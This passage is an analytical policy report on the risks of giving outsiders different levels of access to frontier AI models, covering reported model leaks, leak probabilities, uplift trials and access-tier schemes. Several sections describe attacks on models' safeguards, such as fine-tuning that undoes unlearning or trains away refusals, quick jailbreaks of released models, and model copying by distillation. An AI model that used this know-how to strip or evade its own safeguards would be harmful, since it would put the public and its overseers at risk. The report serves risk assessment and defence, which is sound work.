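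Account monitoring is poorly suited to catching such users because it checks for harmful requests, and a request to build a website looks the same whether a partner or an intruder sends it. A developer would have to look for signs that the wrong person was using the account, such as an evaluation contractor's login calling a model that the contractor was not assigned to evaluate.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who concluded that if a random forum had got into Mythos, China already had too. The inference is weak, because the forum had a contractor's login and a Chinese group would have needed its own. But *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said in June that the White House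 suspected a China-linked group of having reached Mythos. Nobody has said publicly which group it was or how it might have got in, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter in their talks about the export limits.

### What a developer can still do after a leak

OpenAI ended the Sora leak by pausing access for every early user. Meta had no equivalent step, since nobody can recall copies of weights.

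A much larger shutdown followed in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for all users. Two weeks later, the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned soon afterwards.

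The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, though honest users lose it too. But according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), two early users of Mythos Preview, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access after the order, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its own.

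Cutting off a leaked login also doesn't undo what someone has already done with it, and the harm can continue for months. Anthropic's 50 partner organisations found at least 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, an average of about 200 each. An attacker working at half that rate for the two weeks before Bloomberg's report would have found about 50, each useful until someone fixed it. The partners had their own source code and free credits, so an intruder would probably have worked more slowly, and heavy use would have been easier to notice.

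### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose each holder has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. As with copies of the weights, the chance of at least one leak grows with the number of holders, n:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |

The 0.5 per cent is invented, but the last two rows match the growth of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so.

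Anthropic said that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. If such checks halved every holder's chance of leaking, 200 holders would still have a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak, which is higher than the chance for 50 unchecked holders. Counting people instead of organisations changes little. Lindner thinks thousands of employees probably had access to Mythos. If 2,000 people each had a 0.05 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would again be 63 per cent.

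The assumption of independence is doubtful. The Sora testers acted as a group over a shared grievance. An attacker who finds a way into one holder's account will try it on the others. Many holders also rely on the same vendors, so one failure can expose them all. Suppose the whole 0.5 per cent comes from these vendors rather than from the holders' own mistakes.

| Arrangement for 200 holders | Chance of any leak | Holders exposed if it happens |
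|---|---|---|
| Each depends on its own vendor | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten vendors serve 20 holders each | 5% | Usually 20 |
| One vendor serves them all | 0.5% | 200 |

Every row has the same average number of exposed holders, which is one. When holders share a vendor, leaks happen less often but each one exposes more holders. Against an attacker who needs only one login, using a single vendor even appears to be the best protection, because it makes a leak least likely.

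That result is misleading, because a vendor's mistakes normally add to the holders' own. If holders each leak independently at 0.5 per cent and a shared vendor separately has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, the total chance of a leak is 65 per cent for 200 holders and almost 10 per cent for ten. The vendor adds little to the risk with 200 holders but accounts for about half of it with ten, and the developer can't get the total below 5 per cent by shortening the list.

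The Mythos leak fits this picture better than the simple calculation. The forum member got permission through contract work evaluating models, so counting Glasswing's partners would probably have missed it. The breach at Mercor supplied the other half of the method, and could have done so whether or not Mercor had Mythos. A shared vendor, Irregular, was also behind most of the evaluation incidents of 2026.

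A developer can reduce some of these risks with little effort. It can limit each login to the models its holder needs, which would have kept the guessed address from working. It can also keep a list of everyone with access, including contractors, and set each login to expire when the holder's job ends.

### Is a restricted release a security measure?

The best argument for restricting Mythos is that the head start let defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino et al., 2025) had proposed this approach in general terms, calling it "differential access". By late April, Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview. A leak to a few hobbyists does not cancel that benefit, because a public release would have given the same model to every criminal who could pay for it.

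General release with safeguards was also a poor option at the time. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, with protections that blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. The jailbreak that prompted the government's order came within days. According to Lawfare, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all customers and relaxed the safeguards only under its trusted-access programme, but AISI jailbroke the model in six hours.

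The argument against the restriction is that it kept out many defenders as well as attackers. Even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos when the forum users did, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies, which have products to sell, now help decide which defenders get them. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI had released its own restricted cyber model the week before.

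The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release the details that would let others check. He also objects that hardly anyone had patched the flaws Mythos found. If he is right about the model, restricting access to it protected little, because attackers could have used another model.

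Slow patching is the more serious problem. By late May, the project had flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in open-source software and confirmed 1,094 of them, according to The Hacker News (2026) and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. Developers had patched 97, or about 15 a week since the announcement. At that rate, fixing the confirmed flaws alone would take more than a year.

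The head start was shorter than that. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but the open model GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out about three months later. Patching may have sped up since May, because Anthropic said it would shift its support towards fixing flaws, but the open-source volunteers who do much of the work had plenty of reports to work through.

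The restriction on Mythos was a real security measure, and it worked best for organisations that could repair their own software, as Mozilla did. It did much less for open-source projects, whose users had to wait for other people to write and install the fixes. The people who coined "differential access" later concluded in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. Giving more organisations access only helps if they fix flaws fast enough to make up for the higher chance of a leak. A company with no software of its own to repair raises that chance without fixing any flaws.

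## Measuring how much one form of access adds

Nobody has measured the risk that one form of access adds all the way from the person who gets it to the harm that follows. Researchers have measured parts of it by attacking models, counting costs, running trials with volunteers, asking experts and collecting records of real misuse.

### Attacking the same model in different ways

The cleanest comparison keeps the model and the goal the same and changes only what the attacker can do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, here biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved each method's model at eight stages and added one published model, for 65 in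 total.

They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by altering embeddings or activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning. They tested the models on four-option questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original model and four of the methods.

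| Version | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning undid every unlearning method that left the model useful. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but models treated with it often had trouble writing fluently.

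After representation rerouting, tampering recovered 38 points more than prompt attacks did. It added nothing on the original model, which had no unlearning to undo. The prompt attacks were a stronger baseline than plain querying because two of the five needed gradients, but a weaker one because they didn't include skilled people working on a jailbreak for days.

Che and colleagues also suggest using fine-tuning to estimate how badly a model might behave under prompt attacks not yet invented. To test this, AISI staff on the team ran a prompt attack they had kept secret from the others. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so it gives a cautious estimate even for a model the public can only query.

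A paired test needs to measure the ordinary abilities an attack damages as well as the harmful answers it unlocks. *TamperBench* (2026) does this by scoring tampered models on both harmful answers and abilities such as reasoning and coding. The test should also cover every stage that handles a request. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, the provider's own blocking raised a score for telling harmful requests from harmless ones by 55.3 points. Two controllers placed after it changed the score by −4.3 and 0 points. Someone who tested only the finished product might have credited the controllers with the improvement.

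When two attacks both succeed in the end, researchers can compare what each cost in money and time, much as FAR.AI priced universal jailbreaks.

### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, volunteers use different tools to attempt a harmful task or a harmless one that resembles it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because the word implies that AI helps. It recommends that researchers name the AI system, the outcome, the population and what the comparison group uses.

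In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks.

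This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

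Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Their 57 novices answered biology questions and did design work on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

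The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends testing the model alone, to separate real collaboration from people passing on its answers. Computer tasks also don't test the manual skill that held back the laboratory volunteers, who rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The computer figure is the better guide to harm only when that harm requires no physical work.

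The largest planning study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon. It had 527 participants with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools the writers had used. The model passed the threshold for a material difference, set in advance, only for radiological attacks. Amazon then added protections and reports that the model no longer passed the threshold. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the grades are predictions.

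Anthropic had biologists with PhD-level training write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Graders counted the errors that would make the protocol fail, out of a possible 18. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Trials this small can't measure an effect precisely, but they can reveal large differences between models.

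Britain's AISI commissioned a cyber security trial from RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete, and half of the participants could use AI. The gains from AI were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically skilled people. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks.

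The result went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and very little human help. The volunteers had used 2025 models as chatbots. A statistically sound trial can therefore still understate risk because its tools are old.

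Competitions can provide larger samples, but they are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 AI-assisted teams solved challenges at a higher rate than 958 human teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the gap may reflect who chose to enter with it.

### Has any trial varied the level of access?

Almost all of these trials compare access to a model with no access, so they do not show how much a deeper form of access to the same model would add.

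| Trial | What the AI group used | What the comparison group used |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Models with safety classifiers off | Internet |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models with safeguards | Internet |
| Gupta and colleagues | A pre-release model, before Amazon's added protections | Internet |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A helpful-only model | Internet, or Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Models that sometimes refused | No AI |

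Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave one group log-probabilities, gradients, activations, fine-tuning or weights and let another group only query the same model. The closest thing to an exception is a small trial that Anthropic ran in 2024, which found no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues list it as having 30 experts, three groups, and both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Claude 3.

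Sample size is one reason. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If a helpful-only model raised success on a hard laboratory task from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, compared with about 76 in the laboratory trial. For an easier task where success rose from 50 to 70 per cent, 90 people per group would be enough. A trial of access levels should therefore use intermediate tasks that many people can finish.

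Such a trial could use two existing models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and assign volunteers to one or the other at random. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model, with safeguards for high-risk fields in place on Fable 5 and lifted on Mythos 5. Half of the AI users in the RAND trial encountered refusals, and 40 per cent of those users needed three or more follow-ups, so lifting safeguards might mostly save time. A comparison is needed to show whether it also changes which tasks people can finish.

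The results also depend on how well participants follow the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that members of the comparison group may use AI at home. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### Expert estimates and records of misuse

Experts can estimate how much a form of access adds when nobody has run a trial, but their forecasts can be far off. Before the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were about half the forecast for the internet group and a fifth of it for the AI group. A co-author wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised many experts.

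Experts are better at identifying where a plan would fail. Anthropic asked more than a dozen of them to rate from 0 to 4 how useful Mythos Preview would be for a catastrophic weapon. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most in the areas the user knew least about, though one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

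Records of real attacks provide a check on such judgements. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 214 of them (55 per cent) and caused 100 or more casualties in 11 (3 per cent). The study's technical graders gave model-assisted chemical plans an average 11 per cent chance of mass casualties. The model had not materially improved those plans over internet research, so the graders probably overestimated how often such attacks work.

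The records don't show which affordance an attacker used. They also over-represent hosted models, because their developers keep logs. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. To help with decisions about access, each entry would also need to record whether the attacker had used a jailbreak, a fine-tuned copy or an open model.

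### A worked estimate

Suppose a company wants to let 50 vetted researchers fine-tune its best model on the company's computers. The researchers can already query the model with its safeguards on. The figures below are invented for illustration.

A dishonest researcher might misuse the service, or an outsider might steal a researcher's login and misuse it. For each, the estimate multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of getting harmful help, the chance that the company fails to stop the misuse in time, and the average harm. The chance of success without fine-tuning includes success by any other route, such as jailbreaks or open models.

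| | Dishonest researcher | Outsider with a stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance per researcher | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Attempts a year among 50 researchers | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Success without fine-tuning | 20% | 10% |
| Success with fine-tuning | 80% | 50% |
| Company stops it in time | 40% | 50% |
| Harm per success not stopped | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm a year without fine-tuning | $24,000 | $40,000 |
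| Expected harm a year with fine-tuning | $96,000 | $200,000 |
| Added by fine-tuning | $72,000 | $160,000 |

Fine-tuning adds $232,000 of expected harm a year, because it leads to 0.116 extra successful misuses a year, or about one every nine years. For simplicity, the company is assumed to be equally likely to stop an attempt with or without fine-tuning. The chances of 40 and 50 per cent are a little below the 56 per cent of attacks that Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught.

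The next table changes one input at a time, for both kinds of misuser, and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Favourable value | Added harm a year | Unfavourable value | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse or a stolen login | A tenth as high | $23,200 | Five times as high | $1.16 million |
| Success without fine-tuning | 5 points below success with it | $26,000 | Zero | $296,000 |
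| Success with fine-tuning | 5 points above success without it | $26,000 | Certain | $456,000 |
| Company stops it in time | 90% | $44,000 | 10% | $396,000 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $2,320 | $1 billion | $116 million |

Doubling either the number of attempts or the harm per success would double the estimate, but the harm matters more because its plausible range is far wider, from a small fraud to an attack on infrastructure. The average harm also depends heavily on rare disasters. If one success in 1,000 caused $10 billion of damage, the average would rise from $2 million to $12 million, and the added risk would rise to about $1.4 million a year.

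This affects which precautions are worth paying for. If keeping the biology filters on for researchers who study other subjects cut the chance of that disaster by 90%, the added risk would fall to $348,000. Temporary accounts, which Charnock and colleagues recommend, reduce the number of attempts instead. If each researcher needs access for only three months a year, the added risk falls by about three-quarters.

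The estimate so far leaves out the harm from leaked knowledge. Suppose the researchers can also study the company's filters, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a way around them becomes public. If outsiders then used it for 20 successful misuses that each did $2 million of harm, the leak risk would add an expected $400,000 a year, more than the $232,000 from misuse of the accounts.

### Common errors

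An attack success rate does not measure harm. In the worked estimate, fine-tuning raises success by 40 to 60 percentage points, but the extra harm depends far more on who tries and what they do with the answers. The biology questions in the unlearning experiments are also only a proxy, because a model that answers them correctly may still fail to help a novice complete a laboratory procedure.

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Che and colleagues' 65 models all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and they note that others may behave differently. Fine-tuning might add more on a larger model, which may hold more dangerous knowledge to recover. It might instead add less if the larger model can work out what unlearning removed, because prompts alone would then recover it. Running the same paired test on several sizes of one model family would show whether fine-tuning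 adds more or less as models grow.

Weak attackers distort a comparison between levels of access. Deeper access looks more dangerous than it is if the people limited to prompts are unskilled, and safer than it is if the people with deeper access use it badly. Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse than the models they were using, so a more skilled group might have gained more.

Going without an incident is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the 50 researchers have had fine-tuning access for two years. If the yearly chance of misuse or a stolen login were 1 per cent per researcher, as in the estimate, the company would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no incidents in that time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance, so two years without an incident rule out only yearly risks above roughly 3 per cent per researcher. They rule out even less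 if the company might have missed an incident, as Anthropic did for months with its hacking tests.

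## Do access tiers match the jumps in risk?

Nobody has measured the risk of each affordance separately, so people who decide on access usually sort the possible arrangements into a few tiers, with stricter conditions on the higher ones. This saves a developer from assessing every request from scratch, but it only helps if the tiers separate arrangements that differ in risk.

### Four schemes

Two of the main schemes describe how a developer releases a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six options: fully closed, staged release, use through a simple web page or app, an API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and everything else needed to rebuild the model. The ranking is based on releases between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who may have access, as a separate decision because a developer can restrict an API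 or a download to approved people.

Brammer extended this to seven levels for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The scheme has a level for models known only from a published paper. It also separates plain API querying from "modular" API access, which shows researchers more of the system, and separates gated downloads from ungated ones. Brammer rated each level against six risks on a five-step scale from low to high, and calls the scheme "necessarily reductive".

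The other two schemes are for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read the raw chain of thought, use a helpful-only version, turn filters off | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
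| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data, see log-probabilities, change how it samples tokens | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Also see and change activations, use gradients, choose the scoring formula for fine-tuning, inspect the filters directly | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The last column refers to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say the Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice, and they offer their levels as an interpretation of its three standards. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

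Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels in their access-risk matrix for the Royal United Services Institute. Its eight rows are types of access, such as querying the model or changing its internals, and its eight columns are risks, such as theft and jailbreaks. They rated 47 of the 64 combinations and marked the rest as not applicable. A high rating means the access is a main means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access gives meaningful help, and low means it contributes only indirectly.

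The ratings are based on three online workshops held between October and December 2025, comments requested between sessions, a review of drafts early in 2026, published research and reported incidents. The paper calls them indicative and open to reclassification, and says that real data from evaluations should eventually replace some of the judgement. Google supported the project and has its models evaluated by outsiders, so there is reason for some caution, although evaluators also took part and the paper favours giving them meaningful access.

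### A test for boundaries

A boundary between two tiers is in the right place if risk rises more across it than within either tier. To test this, we can imagine giving the same people additional affordances one by one and recording how much each one raises the expected harm.

Suppose a developer does this with 20 vetted evaluators and a well-protected model, following the order of Charnock and colleagues' levels. The misuse figures are invented.

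| Access added | Level | Expected harm a year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain querying | AL1 | 10 | |
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | 11 | 1 |
| Helpful-only version, filters off | AL1 | 60 | 49 |
| Log-probabilities | AL2 | 60 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 | 66 | 6 |
| Activations and gradients, hosted | AL3 | 68 | 2 |
| A copy of the weights | None | 150 | 82 |

In this example, neither boundary between access levels matches a large jump in risk. Risk rises by 50 within AL1, but by only 6 in total from AL1 to AL2 and 2 from AL2 to AL3. The largest rise comes after AL3, from handing over the weights, which Charnock and colleagues' levels don't include.

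The sizes are made up, but the evidence on each affordance supports the pattern for well-protected models. On a model that is easy to jailbreak, the rise of 49 would nearly disappear, and the jump from having a copy of the weights would stand out even more.

The levels are a better guide to how much evaluators can learn about the model's design than to the risk that access adds. Charnock and colleagues designed them to help people describe access clearly, and they say a company can combine levels from different columns in what it offers. Problems arise if a company uses the levels to decide how carefully to vet someone.

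### Testing the release schemes

Four of Brammer's six risks concern what can happen once outsiders have a model. The table shows the ratings as numbers from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Risk | Closed | Paper | Query API | Modular API | Gated download | Ungated download | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unforeseen abilities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
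| Failure to enforce rules | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of human control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the last three rows, the largest rise comes between the modular API and the gated download, so that boundary passes the test. Malicious use never rises by more than one step at a time, but this may reflect the scale more than the risk, because a five-step scale can barely show that one increase is ten times another. Some of the ratings, including all those for loss of human control, also rest only on the working group's judgement.

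The boundary between ungated downloads and full openness looks weaker for misuse. Brammer supports the high rating for fully open models with an experiment that removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Anyone with the weights can do this, so the result applies equally to downloadable models. Brammer also writes that downloads typically leave out some components, "such as the model's training datasets or model weights". This makes it unclear which level first includes the weights, which is the most important thing to know when assessing misuse.

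Solaiman's boundary between API and downloadable access matches a jump in risk for the same reason as Brammer's, which is that the developer loses control of the copies. Staged release is harder to place because it describes a schedule rather than a level of access. Solaiman ranks it below an ordinary chat page, yet it can end with the weights available to everyone. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as a hosted model before releasing its weights. Solaiman notes that someone leaked those weights 12 days after the hosted release.

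Neither scheme gives hosted fine-tuning its own level. Solaiman groups it with query-only APIs under API access. Brammer's modular level explicitly prevents users from modifying the model, so the scheme has no level for the fine-tuning service that OpenAI was already selling in 2023.

### Cases that don't fit

Copying a model by distillation needs only the lowest access tier, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. They give querying a medium rating for model theft and read access to the model's internals a high one. However, their theft column combines two attacks, copying the files, which requires access to the weights, and distillation, which requires the model's answers. Distillation is impossible without querying, so by their own definition querying should get a high rating for that attack. A boundary based on query volume would separate evaluators from copiers better than access level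 does, since both can be at AL1.

Which tier fine-tuning belongs in depends on the access people already have. Casper and colleagues put it in a different tier from log-probabilities, while Charnock and colleagues put the two together. Suppose customers have a well-protected model with its safeguards on. Log-probabilities raise expected harm from 10 to 12, hosted fine-tuning raises it to 50, and gradients raise it to 51. The largest rise, 38, is between log-probabilities and fine-tuning, so Casper and colleagues' grouping works better here. The placement matters much less for evaluators who already have a helpful-only version, since there are no refusals left for fine-tuning to remove.

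Charnock and colleagues reserve the choice of scoring formula for AL3. Choosing the formula gives researchers more ways to look for hidden behaviour, but it adds little for someone who wants to remove refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning already does that.

Write access gets the worst ratings in Hurel and colleagues' matrix. Counting a low rating as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 gives these totals:

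| Type of access | High ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | 4 | 18 |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 16 |
| Reading the model's internals | 2 | 14 |
| Querying | 1 | 13 |
| Training data | 2 | 13 |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 11 |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | 0 | 9 |
| Tools and connections to other systems | 1 | 5 |

Adding ratings is crude, since theft and an expired login staying active may do very different amounts of harm even when both are rated high risk. The totals do show that the ordering depends on judgement. Hurel and colleagues name querying and evaluation data as the lowest-risk types overall, but configuration and tools have lower totals, partly because more of their cells have no rating.

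The first row of the table, the most dangerous type of access, includes both fine-tuning and full write access, which Hurel and colleagues place in different tiers (AL2 and AL3). The row is rated high for tampering, but an evaluator who alters a private copy can't harm other users unless the developer later deploys it. Keeping that copy separate from the deployed model therefore removes much of this risk without taking away the evaluator's access.

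Schemes disagree most about removing safeguards. Charnock and colleagues place turning off the filters in their lowest level, but Hurel and colleagues list "safety control modification" under write access. The same change to a model can therefore fall in the least or the most sensitive group, depending on which paper a contract cites.

Charnock and colleagues placed helpful-only models at the black-box level because of how they read the Code. They say it requires signatories to give outside evaluators versions with the fewest safety mitigations for monitoring released models. They infer that evaluators should probably get such versions before release too, since the risks and costs are similar. Their argument about what evaluators need is reasonable, and they warn elsewhere that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. But "black-box" sounds harmless, and a manager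 who saw only the level might approve a helpful-only model with the checks suited to an ordinary account.

Finally, a single tier can include both hosted white-box access and a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues' AL3, for example, covers full access to the weights and the model's internal states. The developer can withdraw hosted access but not a copy of the weights, so a boundary between the two would easily pass the test.

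### Can an interface make deeper access safe?

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can offer the deepest kinds of access with little extra risk of a leak. Auditors would use an interface that runs their calculations on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service already did for one kind of calculation. A more flexible version would give auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data, so they could develop tests for the developer to run on the real ones.

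For work that doesn't fit such an interface, auditors could work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Contracts, training and rules against conflicts of interest would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues conclude that, with these measures, the risk of leaks could be comparable to that of common existing practices.

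The main technical objection, which they raise themselves, is that an interface can leak the weights through its results, for example by returning products of weights and activations from which someone could work out the weights. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request. They also describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, and that the secure computing tools proposed for it still needed to become more efficient.

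A second objection is that an interface can protect a model's files without stopping evaluators from sharing what they learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The added risk from evaluators may also be small. If 1,000 employees can already see a model's internals, and each evaluator is as likely to leak something as each employee, six evaluators raise the expected number of leaks by 0.6 per cent. The argument that evaluators add little risk is weaker for a small company, or for a secret that only ten employees know.

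The most serious objection is that the argument covers leaks of the weights but not misuse. An interface keeps the weights just as safe when it lets every customer fine-tune a strong model as when it returns gradients to six auditors, but fine-tuning also lets customers train away the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues were writing about audits and didn't propose opening such an interface to the public, so their argument justifies deeper access only for auditors.

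### One ladder or several properties

An alternative to a ladder is to record the properties that make an arrangement risky. Four explain most of the cases above: whether outsiders can change the model, whether the safeguards are gone, whether the developer can revoke access, and how many people have access.

| Arrangement | Charnock and colleagues' level | Can change the model | Safeguards removed | Can be taken back | Holders |
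|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities on a public API | AL2 | No | No | Yes | Any customer |
| Helpful-only version for one evaluation firm | AL1 | No | Yes | Yes | A few staff |
| Activation editing on site, filters on | AL3 | Yes, for a session | Refusals only | Yes | A few staff |
| Hosted fine-tuning on sale | AL2 | Yes, in a lasting copy | Refusals only, if filters hold | Yes | Any customer |
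| Weights sent to one university | None | Yes | Yes | No | One institution, until a leak |
| Published weights | None | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone |

The first two rows show the advantage of using properties instead of a ladder. A ladder ranks log-probabilities above the helpful-only model, but the properties show that the helpful-only model needs closer vetting. Each property also suggests a control. If the safeguards are off, the developer can vet users and seal the environment. If users can change the model, the developer can keep their copies away from other customers. If many people have access, the developer needs monitoring that links accounts. If the developer can't revoke access, it has to do its checks before granting it.

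Describing access by separate properties is more complex than using levels. Even if each property has only two possible values, there are 16 combinations, compared with three levels. Some arrangements may also be impossible to rank, such as one that removes safeguards for five people and one that gives fine-tuning to thousands. With levels, a regulator can write "at least AL2" into a rule, and an evaluator can quickly tell whether a company complied. Hurel and colleagues recommend a shared set of levels for this reason, with adjustments for sensitivity, timing and scale.

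The properties multiply one another's effects, so turning them into points and adding them would bring back the ladder's faults. Suppose each person with a safeguard-free version has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. Five holders would produce 0.005 misuses a year on average, and 50,000 would produce 50. A system that gave one point for missing safeguards and another for having many holders would score these two cases one point apart, although the second has 10,000 times the expected misuse.

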